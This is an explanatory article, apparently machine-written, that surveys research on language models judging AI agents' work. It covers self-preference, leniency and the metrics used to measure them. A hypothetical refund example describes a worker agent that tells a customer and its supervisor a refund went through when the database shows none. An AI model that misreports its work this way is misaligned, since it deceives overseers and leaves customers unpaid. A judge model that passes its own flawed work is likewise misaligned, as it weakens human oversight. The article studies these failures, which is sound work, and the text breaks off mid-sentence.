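# Self-preference and leniency in language models that judge the work of AI agents

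## Language models as judges and supervisors of agents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run code, send messages or change records in a database. Language models increasingly check the work of agents, and sometimes a model checks its own work. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. It scores a piece of work, compares it with another, or passes or fails it. Language models were first used to judge chatbots' answers and now also judge the work of agents, where a wrong verdict can leave a customer without a refund or put faulty code into a live product.

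Critics suspect that judges favor work from their own model or a related one, give high marks to work that is polished but wrong, and accept an agent's claim that it finished a task as proof that it did. How far a judge's approval can be trusted depends on how common these faults are and on what the judge could see when it gave its verdict.

### What a judge does

In the simplest arrangement, the judge compares two answers to a question and names the better one. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation as criteria. Comparison suits open-ended questions because it is often easier to say which of two essays is better than to score either one. However, it yields only a ranking, so the judge still picks a winner when both answers are wrong. Developers also compare whole runs of agents this way. In *AgentLens* (2026),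 a system for reviewing coding agents, the judge receives the records of two agents that handled the same request, along with an earlier review of each run. It compares them on one dimension at a time, such as tool use or test quality.

A judge can also score a single answer. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* has a prompt for this too, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Many developers add a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer to compare against. Without either, the score depends on how the judge interprets the scale.

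When language models judge agents, they usually decide only whether the run succeeded. The judge passes or fails a trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests judges of agents operating ordinary computer software, describes the job as deciding whether the environment reached the goal, whatever the agent claims. Its trajectories run to as many as 100 steps, and a judge can easily base its verdict on only part of one.

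In all these formats the ordinary judge only reads. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it (the task, a rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Nothing outside x and C can affect the result. If the decisive fact sits in a file or a database and the record does not mention it, the judge has no way to find it. A tool-using judge can: it runs code, queries databases and opens files before it gives a verdict.

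### Where judges work, and why people cannot read everything

An early use of judges was benchmarking, where a judge can compare thousands of pairs of answers overnight to determine which of two models answers better. Developers then began using judges in training, as You and colleagues describe. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called a reward, and the training process makes highly rewarded behavior more frequent. When a judge supplies the reward, training also reinforces behavior that the judge rewards by mistake. For example, a judge that accepts unfinished tasks trains the next model to say it has finished. Developers also use judges to filter machine-written training data, keeping the examples that the judge approves.

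Code review is the use that most working engineers will have encountered. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the company's platform by March 2026. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported that 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so had an interest in showing that review is under strain.

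Supervisor agents assign work to other agents, called worker agents, and decide whether to accept the results. An example that Anthropic publishes for developers pairs a writer with a grader. The writer drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader fetches every web page the brief cites, searches it for the quoted words, checks that the quotation supports the claim, and scores the brief against a seven-item checklist. If something is missing, the draft goes back to the writer, and no person needs to read it in between.

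Language models are used as judges because there is too much work for people to label by hand. Human annotation is slow and expensive, and annotators disagree with one another. In a study by Sun and colleagues, labeling 1,019 trajectories, with three independent readers for each and senior reviewers for the disputed ones, took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes of labor per trajectory. Training can require millions of verdicts, and at that rate one million would take one person nearly 400 working years.

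Software teams face a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a March 2026 announcement, reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year and that many changes were skimmed instead of read closely. The company responded by having a team of agents review nearly every proposed change, but it left approval to a person. When a supervisor agent closes cases on its own, no person approves the decision.

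### A refund that never happened

Suppose a shop runs its customer service with two agents, a supervisor and a worker. A customer has returned a $64 pair of headphones and wants a refund. The supervisor hands the case to the worker, which looks up the order, reads the returns policy and calls the tool that issues refunds. The payment system times out, and the database shows no refund. The worker nevertheless tells the customer that the money is on its way. It then reports to the supervisor that it found the order, confirmed that the return was within the time limit, issued the refund and informed the customer. The supervisor must now close the case or send it back.

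Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes the same pattern in an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task that the state of the environment shows it did not complete. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands the customer to a person, so somebody picks up the case. False successes are common in some customer-service settings, and nobody looks at the case again until the customer complains.

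Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's example refund task combines several graders. One is a model that uses a rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and relied on the policy it had looked up. Another is a state check, which tests the database directly and passes only if the refund's status is "processed". The shop's worker agent could score full marks on the rubric and fail the state check.

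What the supervisor can verify depends on what it can access. If it sees only the report, it can't distinguish a real refund from an imaginary one. If it sees the trajectory, the time-out is there, but perhaps as one line among hundreds. If it can query the database, it can check with a single lookup whether the refund was made.

Suppose the supervisor wrongly approves the worker's report and closes the case. One possible reason is that both run on the same model, and the supervisor would have sent the report back if another model had written it. This is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor output that it produced itself. Family preference extends this to models from the same developer or lineage. A related bias, self-attribution bias, occurs when a judge rates an action more favorably because the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier action.

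To test for self-preference, an investigator could give the same report to judges built on several models and check whether the judge that shares the worker's model scores it unusually high, after adjusting for how generous each judge is in general. To test the effect of self-attribution, the investigator could keep the text fixed and change only the apparent author. Favor in either test is not enough to establish bias, because a judge is right to prefer a model's reports if they really are more reliable than its rivals'. The investigator therefore also needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judge.

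The judge may instead have approved the work because the report is polished. It is courteous and itemized, and it cites the right clause of the policy. Human raters show a similar effect, called halo. They form a general impression of a person as good or inferior, and their marks for separate qualities follow it. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the study of halo to work by Thorndike in 1920. A judge model would show the equivalent if it gave a high mark for accuracy because the prose was clear. In a variant of the example, the worker refunds $46 instead of $64, and both figures appear in the report. A judge that passes this work has missed an error that is visible in the report. Rewriting the report in clumsy prose, with the error left in, would show whether polish made the difference.

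A supervisor can accept a claim that a task is complete even when the claim is unpolished. A worker that returned only the words "refund issued" might get the same approval, because the supervisor treated the statement as proof. To test for this, researchers can delete the claim from the record and see whether the verdict changes. Replacing the supervisor with a model from another developer might fix self-preference, but it wouldn't help the customer if the new supervisor also accepts claims without checking them.

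### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge that errs more often by accepting bad work than by rejecting good work has a leniency bias. The term comes from research on how people rate one another's work. Saal and colleagues credit it to Kneeland, who in 1929 used "lenient" for raters whose scores were well above the midpoint of the scale. This definition was awkward because a firm that hires well should have employees above the midpoint. Later definitions compared the rating with the person's true performance. Psychologists could seldom observe true performance, but when an agent handles refunds, the database shows it.

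*Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* (Cheng, Hui and Cascio, 2017) lists several motives people have for leniency, including the fear that a subordinate's bad rating reflects on the rater and the wish to stay on good terms. Calling a judge model biased means only that its errors lean in one direction instead of canceling out. It doesn't imply that the model has such motives. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) notes that statistical bias can arise "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent".

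In an example with ten refund cases, the worker agent reports a refund in every case, but the database contains only six refunds. The judge scores each report from 0 to 100 on the likelihood that the refund went through, and accepts reports that score 50 or higher.

| Run | Refund in database | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95 | accept |
| 2 | yes | 90 | accept |
| 3 | yes | 85 | accept |
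| 4 | yes | 80 | accept |
| 5 | yes | 70 | accept |
| 6 | yes | 40 | reject |
| 7 | no | 88 | accept |
| 8 | no | 75 | accept |
| 9 | no | 60 | accept |
| 10 | no | 20 | reject |

Success recall is the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts, here five of six, or 83%. Failure recall is the share of failed runs that it rejects, here one of four, or 25%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here six of ten, or 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, about 54%. The judge is lenient because it accepted three failed runs and rejected only one successful run. Sun and colleagues found that judges of computer-use agents are generally lenient.

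If the worker agent improves until nine refunds in ten go through, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Its success recall is 100% and its failure recall is zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The shop wanted a supervisor to catch the one refund in ten that fails, and the accuracy figure hides that this judge misses it. Raw accuracy is also misleading when most runs fail, a setting in which Sun and colleagues call it "a trap". If 70% of runs fail, a judge that rejects everything is 70% accurate.

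If true and false reports are worded identically, a judge that only reads them has a balanced accuracy of one half. When it accepts a share *a* of the reports, its success recall is *a* and its failure recall is 1 − *a*, which average to one half for any *a*. Instructing the judge to be stricter makes it accept fewer failures but reject more successes. Real reports do differ somewhat, and a judge without tools can rely only on those differences.

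The last measure, AUROC, depends on the order of the scores and not on the pass mark. It is the chance that the judge scores a random item of one class above a random item of the other, here a real refund above a missing one. The table has six real refunds and four missing ones, which makes 24 pairs. The real refund has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. A judge that gives every run the same score also gets 0.5, because a tie counts as half.

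AUROC helps show whether raising the pass mark can correct a judge's leniency. If the pass mark in the table rises from 50 to 78, the judge catches three of the four missing refunds and still accepts four of the six real ones. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the scores has not changed. When a judge's AUROC is near 0.5, raising the pass mark doesn't help, because it rejects about the same share of good work as of bad.

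These figures don't account for which model wrote each report. To test for self-preference, an investigator has to calculate them separately for reports from the judge's own model and reports from other models, and compare them. Even a clear gap may not be self-preference, because one model's false reports may be harder for any judge to detect.

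## Do models prefer their own answers? The first experiments and their recheck

Researchers first measured self-preference on short texts, because several models can write about the same subject and each can then compare the results. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 favored its own news summaries, and that models that recognized their own text more reliably also favored it more. Later studies examined how much of this preference the quality of the text justified. A recheck published in 2026 attributes most of the preference to judges' difficulty with questions they can't answer themselves.

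### Recognizing and favoring one's own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues drew 2,000 articles from two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 each summarized the articles. A model then read an article and two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The researchers used one prompt to ask which summary it preferred and another to ask which one it had written.

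The model could answer only "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer, repeated the question with the summaries in the opposite order, and averaged the results. A score of 0.5 means the model favored neither summary, and 1.0 means it always chose its own with full confidence. "Preference" here means only this tendency to favor one summary. The researchers don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

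| Score | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.514 | 0.535 | 0.672 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.747 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.582 | 0.705 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.912 |

Only GPT-4 scored well above 0.5 throughout. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the summaries changed places, compared with 25% for GPT-4. Llama 2 was therefore mostly choosing by position, which is why it looks impartial in the table.

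To check whether GPT-4's summaries were better, the researchers hired 20 annotators, who made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favored its own summaries much more strongly. However, all three models favored themselves most strongly against human-written summaries, which the annotators did not compare, so part of GPT-4's high score has no human benchmark.

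The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on a small set of examples, to recognize its own summaries. Training on 500 XSUM articles raised its recognition score on other XSUM articles from 0.535 to 0.896. Its preference score also rose, from 0.582 to 0.898, although the training examples covered only authorship. Across many such runs, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Panickssery and colleagues offered this as initial evidence that models favor their own text because they recognize it.

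Their control runs complicate that account. They trained models on unrelated choices, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line relating recognition to preference. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference on that dataset. The researchers read this as a sign that the link holds however the training changes recognition. But the recognition and preference prompts both ask for a choice between two summaries, and a model trained to pick the longer one may do so whichever question it is asked. Both scores would then move together even if recognition had no effect on preference.

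Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for the quality of each summary. They relied on indirect evidence: when two models judged the same pairs, their preference scores for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If two models each pick their own summary on 60% of articles, they must both do so on at least 20% of articles, where they can't both be right. This suggests some undeserved favor but doesn't identify the cause.

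### Familiar text

A judge might favor its own writing without recognizing it, simply because the writing is the kind of text it would produce. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

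perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading everything before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means familiar text. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model built it from tokens that it considered likely.

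Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person saw answers from two models and voted for one or declared a tie. They measured self-preference as a judge's rate of agreement with people who preferred its own answer, minus its rate of agreement with people who preferred the rival's. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when people preferred its answer, and in 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the rival's. The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight judges. Most of the others scored near zero, and three slightly undervalued their own answers.

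This figure may overstate how wrong GPT-4 was. People had chosen its answer in 88% of the pairs, so many of the pairs it lost were probably close. Some were matters of taste. In one, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave only the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, but neither list was incorrect.

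To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with people's. Most judges favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most models, the pattern was about the same whether or not a pair included the judge's own answer, so the researchers concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text, whoever wrote it. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexity figures. They did find the same preference for low-perplexity text in later Llama models.

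*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested the role of style, by having an outside model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style. On the paper's measure of bias, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points when both answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell only from 8.4 to 5.9 after a humorous rewrite. Style therefore explains part of the self-preference, and the rest may come from the content of the answers.

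If familiarity causes self-preference, hiding the author's name from a supervisor agent will not make the supervisor neutral, because reports from a worker agent built on the same model would still be familiar to it. Reports from a worker built on a related model might be familiar too.

### When a model's own answers are better

Neither GPT-4 result shows how much of the self-preference was deserved, because a strong model should usually prefer its own answers to weaker models' answers. Two studies from 2025 looked for more reliable measures of quality.

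Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and programming tasks from MBPP+, which includes tests of whether the code works. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose either answer or call a tie. The researchers used the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct to separate deserved from undeserved favor.

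The models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the study, chose its own answer on such a mathematics pair, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately on all three kinds of task.

Judges did much worse when their own answer was the wrong one. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs where that answer was wrong and the rival's was right. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, was about 30%. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer errors but are more likely to choose their own answer when it is wrong.

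The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average of the rates against seven rivals. The rate was 100% against five of them, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small, the hardest opponents for most of the judges. A model of this size rarely fails a problem that a very small one solves, so some of the 100% rates probably come from a handful of problems.

For the many tasks that have no answer key, Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed using outside judges. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer minus the share in which three outside models pick that answer. The outside models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the tasks covered general instructions, truthfulness and translation from German.

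In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the same set of answers, which the two had written. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time and the outside judges picked them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two models alone would make Qwen appear to favor itself.

The method depends on the quality of the outside judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared them with human annotators on 100 instructions. Overall, the outside judges preferred the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time, and people preferred it 63% of the time. The judges and the people agreed on 74 of the instructions. Raters choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 54, so the outside judges are useful for averages but unreliable on any single answer. They are also language models, and may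 share preferences that people don't have.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in large models. The DBG score was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Chen, Wei and colleagues found that large models favored their own wrong answers more than small models did. The two findings are compatible because the DBG score covers all answers, while the 86% figure covers only pairs in which the judge was wrong, which are rare for a strong model.

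### Comparing a judge's errors with other models' errors

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be favoring itself, or it may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, in which case it would make the same mistake about anyone's work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tries to separate these two explanations.

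They start from the probability that a judge votes for its own answer over that of a reference model. The average of this probability over all questions is the self-preference score. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is the better one, according to an answer key or outside judges. Bias is the self-preference score minus accuracy, and it splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognized merit

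Unearned credit is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognized merit is the average probability that it votes against its own answer when that answer is better.

Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60% of questions. It votes for its own answer with probability 0.9 when that answer is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Its self-preference score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and its bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The formula also gives 0.10, because unearned credit adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and unrecognized merit subtracts 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

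Because of the subtraction, a judge that regularly votes for its own bad answers can still have a bias of zero if it also often overlooks its own good ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned credit. A strong model can also have a low overall bias and still favor its own bad answers. If its answer is better on 95% of questions and its unearned credit is 0.86, that credit adds only 0.05 × 0.86, or about 0.04, to its overall bias.

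Their test replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a math problem is 21. The reference model answered 21 and the judge answered 17. The researchers look for a third model, the proxy, that also got the problem wrong, perhaps with 19. They ask the judge to compare 17 with 21, and then 19 with 21. The judge did not write the proxy's answer, so a vote for that answer can't be self-preference. If several proxies failed the problem, the researchers average the results.

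In the example with 60% accuracy, the judge gave its own worse answers a probability of 0.40. If it gives the proxies' equally bad answers 0.35, only 0.05 of the 0.40 is specific to its own work. Over all questions, this excess adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the bias instead of 0.16. A statistical test then checks whether the excess is larger than chance would produce.

### What the recheck found

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to the setups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen teams. They used 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the proxy comparison removed 89.6% of the unearned credit, a share they attribute to the judge's uncertainty on questions it finds hard. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 26 no longer showed statistically significant self-preference.

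The 89.6% figure is an average of percentage reductions over 50 of the 54 combinations, leaving out the four on news summaries. In some of the 50, the judge favored the proxy's bad answer over its own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on the conference's website says that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, but the results show it absent in about half.

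The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Unearned credit (%) | Excess over proxy (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 30.0 | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| Gemma-2-9b | AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
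| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |

On the reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 36.5%. The 30% figure had made it look biased, but the comparison shows no preference for its own answers. Gemma-2-9b, by contrast, favored its own inferior answers roughly twice as often as comparable ones from other models, and uncertainty alone does not explain the gap.

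GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries, which had drawn attention to the subject, disappeared in this test, as did GPT-3.5's. The evidence is weaker here than for the other tasks because GPT-4's proxies were large models released after it, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the reference, in which case GPT-4 would have been right to favor them.

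Roytburg and colleagues checked whether their proxies were a fair match. The rates at which a judge's answers and its proxies' answers beat the reference were closely correlated (0.85). Results were broadly similar when they used only proxies with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those of similar overall ability. Leaving out proxies from the judge's own family also made little difference. This check matters because a judge that favors its relatives would support their bad answers too, and the subtraction would hide that favoritism.

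The evidence that uncertainty is the cause is more tentative. The researchers measured how evenly the judge split its probability between the two answers, since an uncertain judge stays close to 50-50. Judges were about as uncertain over their own bad answers as over the proxies'. This fits the explanation but does not prove it. Models trained on similar data can also learn the same error, and a judge that has learned it may confidently accept the wrong answer, whichever model wrote it.

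The remaining self-preference is concentrated in the larger models. On MMLU, the excess over the proxy rises steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 in the 72-billion-parameter model. It rises similarly on AlpacaEval. The larger models are also the ones developers have good reason to choose as judges, because they are more accurate overall.

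The proxy test measures only part of what matters for a supervisor that has to approve work. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong MMLU answers a 65% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 42%. If it had supervised a worker from another developer, it would have made fewer errors but still approved a lot of wrong work.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

The judges in most of these experiments gave a verdict immediately. Developers often ask a judge to reason step by step first, and some models now do this by default. Results are mixed on whether this reduces self-preference.

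Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning clearly made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers. On mathematics pairs where Qwen2.5-7B was wrong and its rival was right, the model chose its own answer 57% of the time without reasoning and 19% of the time with it. A related model trained for long reasoning did so 17% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B improved less, from 71% to 56%, while its long-reasoning counterpart chose its own answer 35% of the time. The benefit was smaller on general knowledge, where reasoning can't easily supply a missing fact.

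Reasoning models were not reliably less biased by the DBG scores of Chen, Wang and colleagues. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 2.6 points. Of two reasoning models built on the same base, one was less biased, at 0.6, and the other was more biased, at 4.8.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the reasoning experiment with proxies and got mixed results. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned first, its excess over the proxy rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on mathematics but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU also fell, from 23.3 to 9.7 points. The comparison is rough because the number of questions also changed, from 29 to 148 for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

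The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Reasoning can reduce the number of bad votes by helping a judge notice that an answer is wrong. But if the judge notices other models' errors more readily than its own, the excess over the proxy can still grow. Reasoning is probably worth having in a judge because it helps catch errors, but these results don't show that it makes the judge neutral.

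### Newer models

Most of the models in the recheck date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind those in use in late 2026. Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models, but neither used proxies.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 620 medical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, which carried no author labels. On average, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, with or without a scoring rubric. The average gap was 1.22 places.

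Every judge ranks the same answer, so good writing alone does not produce the gap. A small part of the gap comes from the ranking itself, because each outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all the judges do this equally, it accounts for about an eighth of the 1.22 places. A more serious limitation is that the study had no answer key. A model that treats drug interactions as essential, for instance, will mention them in its own answers and reward them in any model's answers. It would then rank its own answers highly because it applies the same standards to writing and judging.

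Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing from the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences as ingredients for a story, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Although none of the wording was the model's own, a selection still reflected the model's taste, and a simple classifier could identify its source about half the time.

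Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. GPT-5.5 did so by 0.86 points, but other judges also tended to give high scores to the strong selectors' choices. Adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge left an overall advantage of 0.18 points. Two of the judges had given nearly everything the same marks, and without them the advantage was 0.003 points. Dropping judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, but a second analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

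The contrast with the medical study fits the idea that judges respond to familiar writing, although the tasks and statistical controls also differed. Hiding the source also mattered, because selections scored about 0.4 points higher on average when Chae and colleagues labeled them as the judge's own than when they attributed them to another model, regardless of the actual source.

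## Checklist grading and favor toward related models

Developers often replace general scores with a checklist, which gives the judge less discretion. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score depends on how many the work meets. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference often persists even when a program can check every criterion, which suggests that vague standards are not its only cause.

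### How judges mark their own failures

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models grade their own and each other's outputs. The models came from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's models (GPT-5 and the open model GPT-oss-120B). One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Another, LiveCodeBench, has programming problems, and each hidden test of the code served as a criterion, giving 5,685 criteria for 177 problems.

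In an example from the IFEval grading prompt, a user asks for a sentence in all lower case, and the answer is "Here is a sentence". The capital H means the answer fails the criterion "The sentence is all in lowercase". A program that checks every letter will catch this, but a judge can overlook one letter in an answer that is otherwise what the user wanted and wrongly mark the criterion as met.

The measure of bias uses only criteria that the output really failed:

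overestimation rate = failed criteria marked as met ÷ all failed criteria

This rate is 100% minus failure recall, applied to individual criteria. The self-preference ratio is the judge's rate on its own outputs divided by its average rate on the outputs of unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient toward all models has a ratio of 1.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed itself on seven. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger, with eight judges significantly above 1. These are the results there for the largest judge of each family:

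| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

A judge with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 27B marked about half of all failed tests as passed, regardless of which model wrote the code. GPT-5 was excellent at judging unrelated models' code but poor at judging its own.

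GPT-5's ratio may be high partly because its failures are hard to spot. Its code passed 94% of the tests, so the remaining errors are probably subtle, while a weaker model's code may fail in obvious ways. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed. GPT-5 still passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, and the 95% interval for the Claude figure runs from 3.1 to 12.8.

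Difficulty alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap. Favoritism could explain it, but so could a repeated error. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread the problem the same way when it grades the code, and so pass its own mistake without favoring its own work.

More reasoning did not consistently reduce the ratio on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% when it reasoned, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

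### The worst kinds of criteria

The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria. Many of the criteria are matters of judgment that no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model by 10.9. Both Llama models graded themselves more harshly than they graded others. In some of these cases the judge may have been right and the majority wrong.

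The researchers then estimated which kinds of criteria increase a judge's errors in its own favor. Criteria about emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled the odds of such an error, compared with criteria that had no assigned theme. Criteria about communication raised the odds by an estimated factor of 6.5, but with a wide interval of 1.1 to 38. Negative criteria, which deduct points for faults such as "Is overly verbose", raised the odds by only 8%. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, had no clear effect.

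### Judges from the same family

Pombal and colleagues also report a ratio of 11.9 for GPT-5's relatives on LiveCodeBench, but this seems to include GPT-5's own code, which their definition excludes. GPT-5 passed its own failures 20.15 times as often as those of unrelated models, and 5.49 times as often as those of GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the study. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of about 3.67 for GPT-oss-120B alone, and the average of 20.15 and 3.67 is the published 11.91. The corrected ratio still indicates favor toward the relative, or errors that the two models share.

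An earlier study used human scores to separate favor from quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, including correctness and completeness, and the nine models rated the same answers. The researchers fitted this equation, simplified here:

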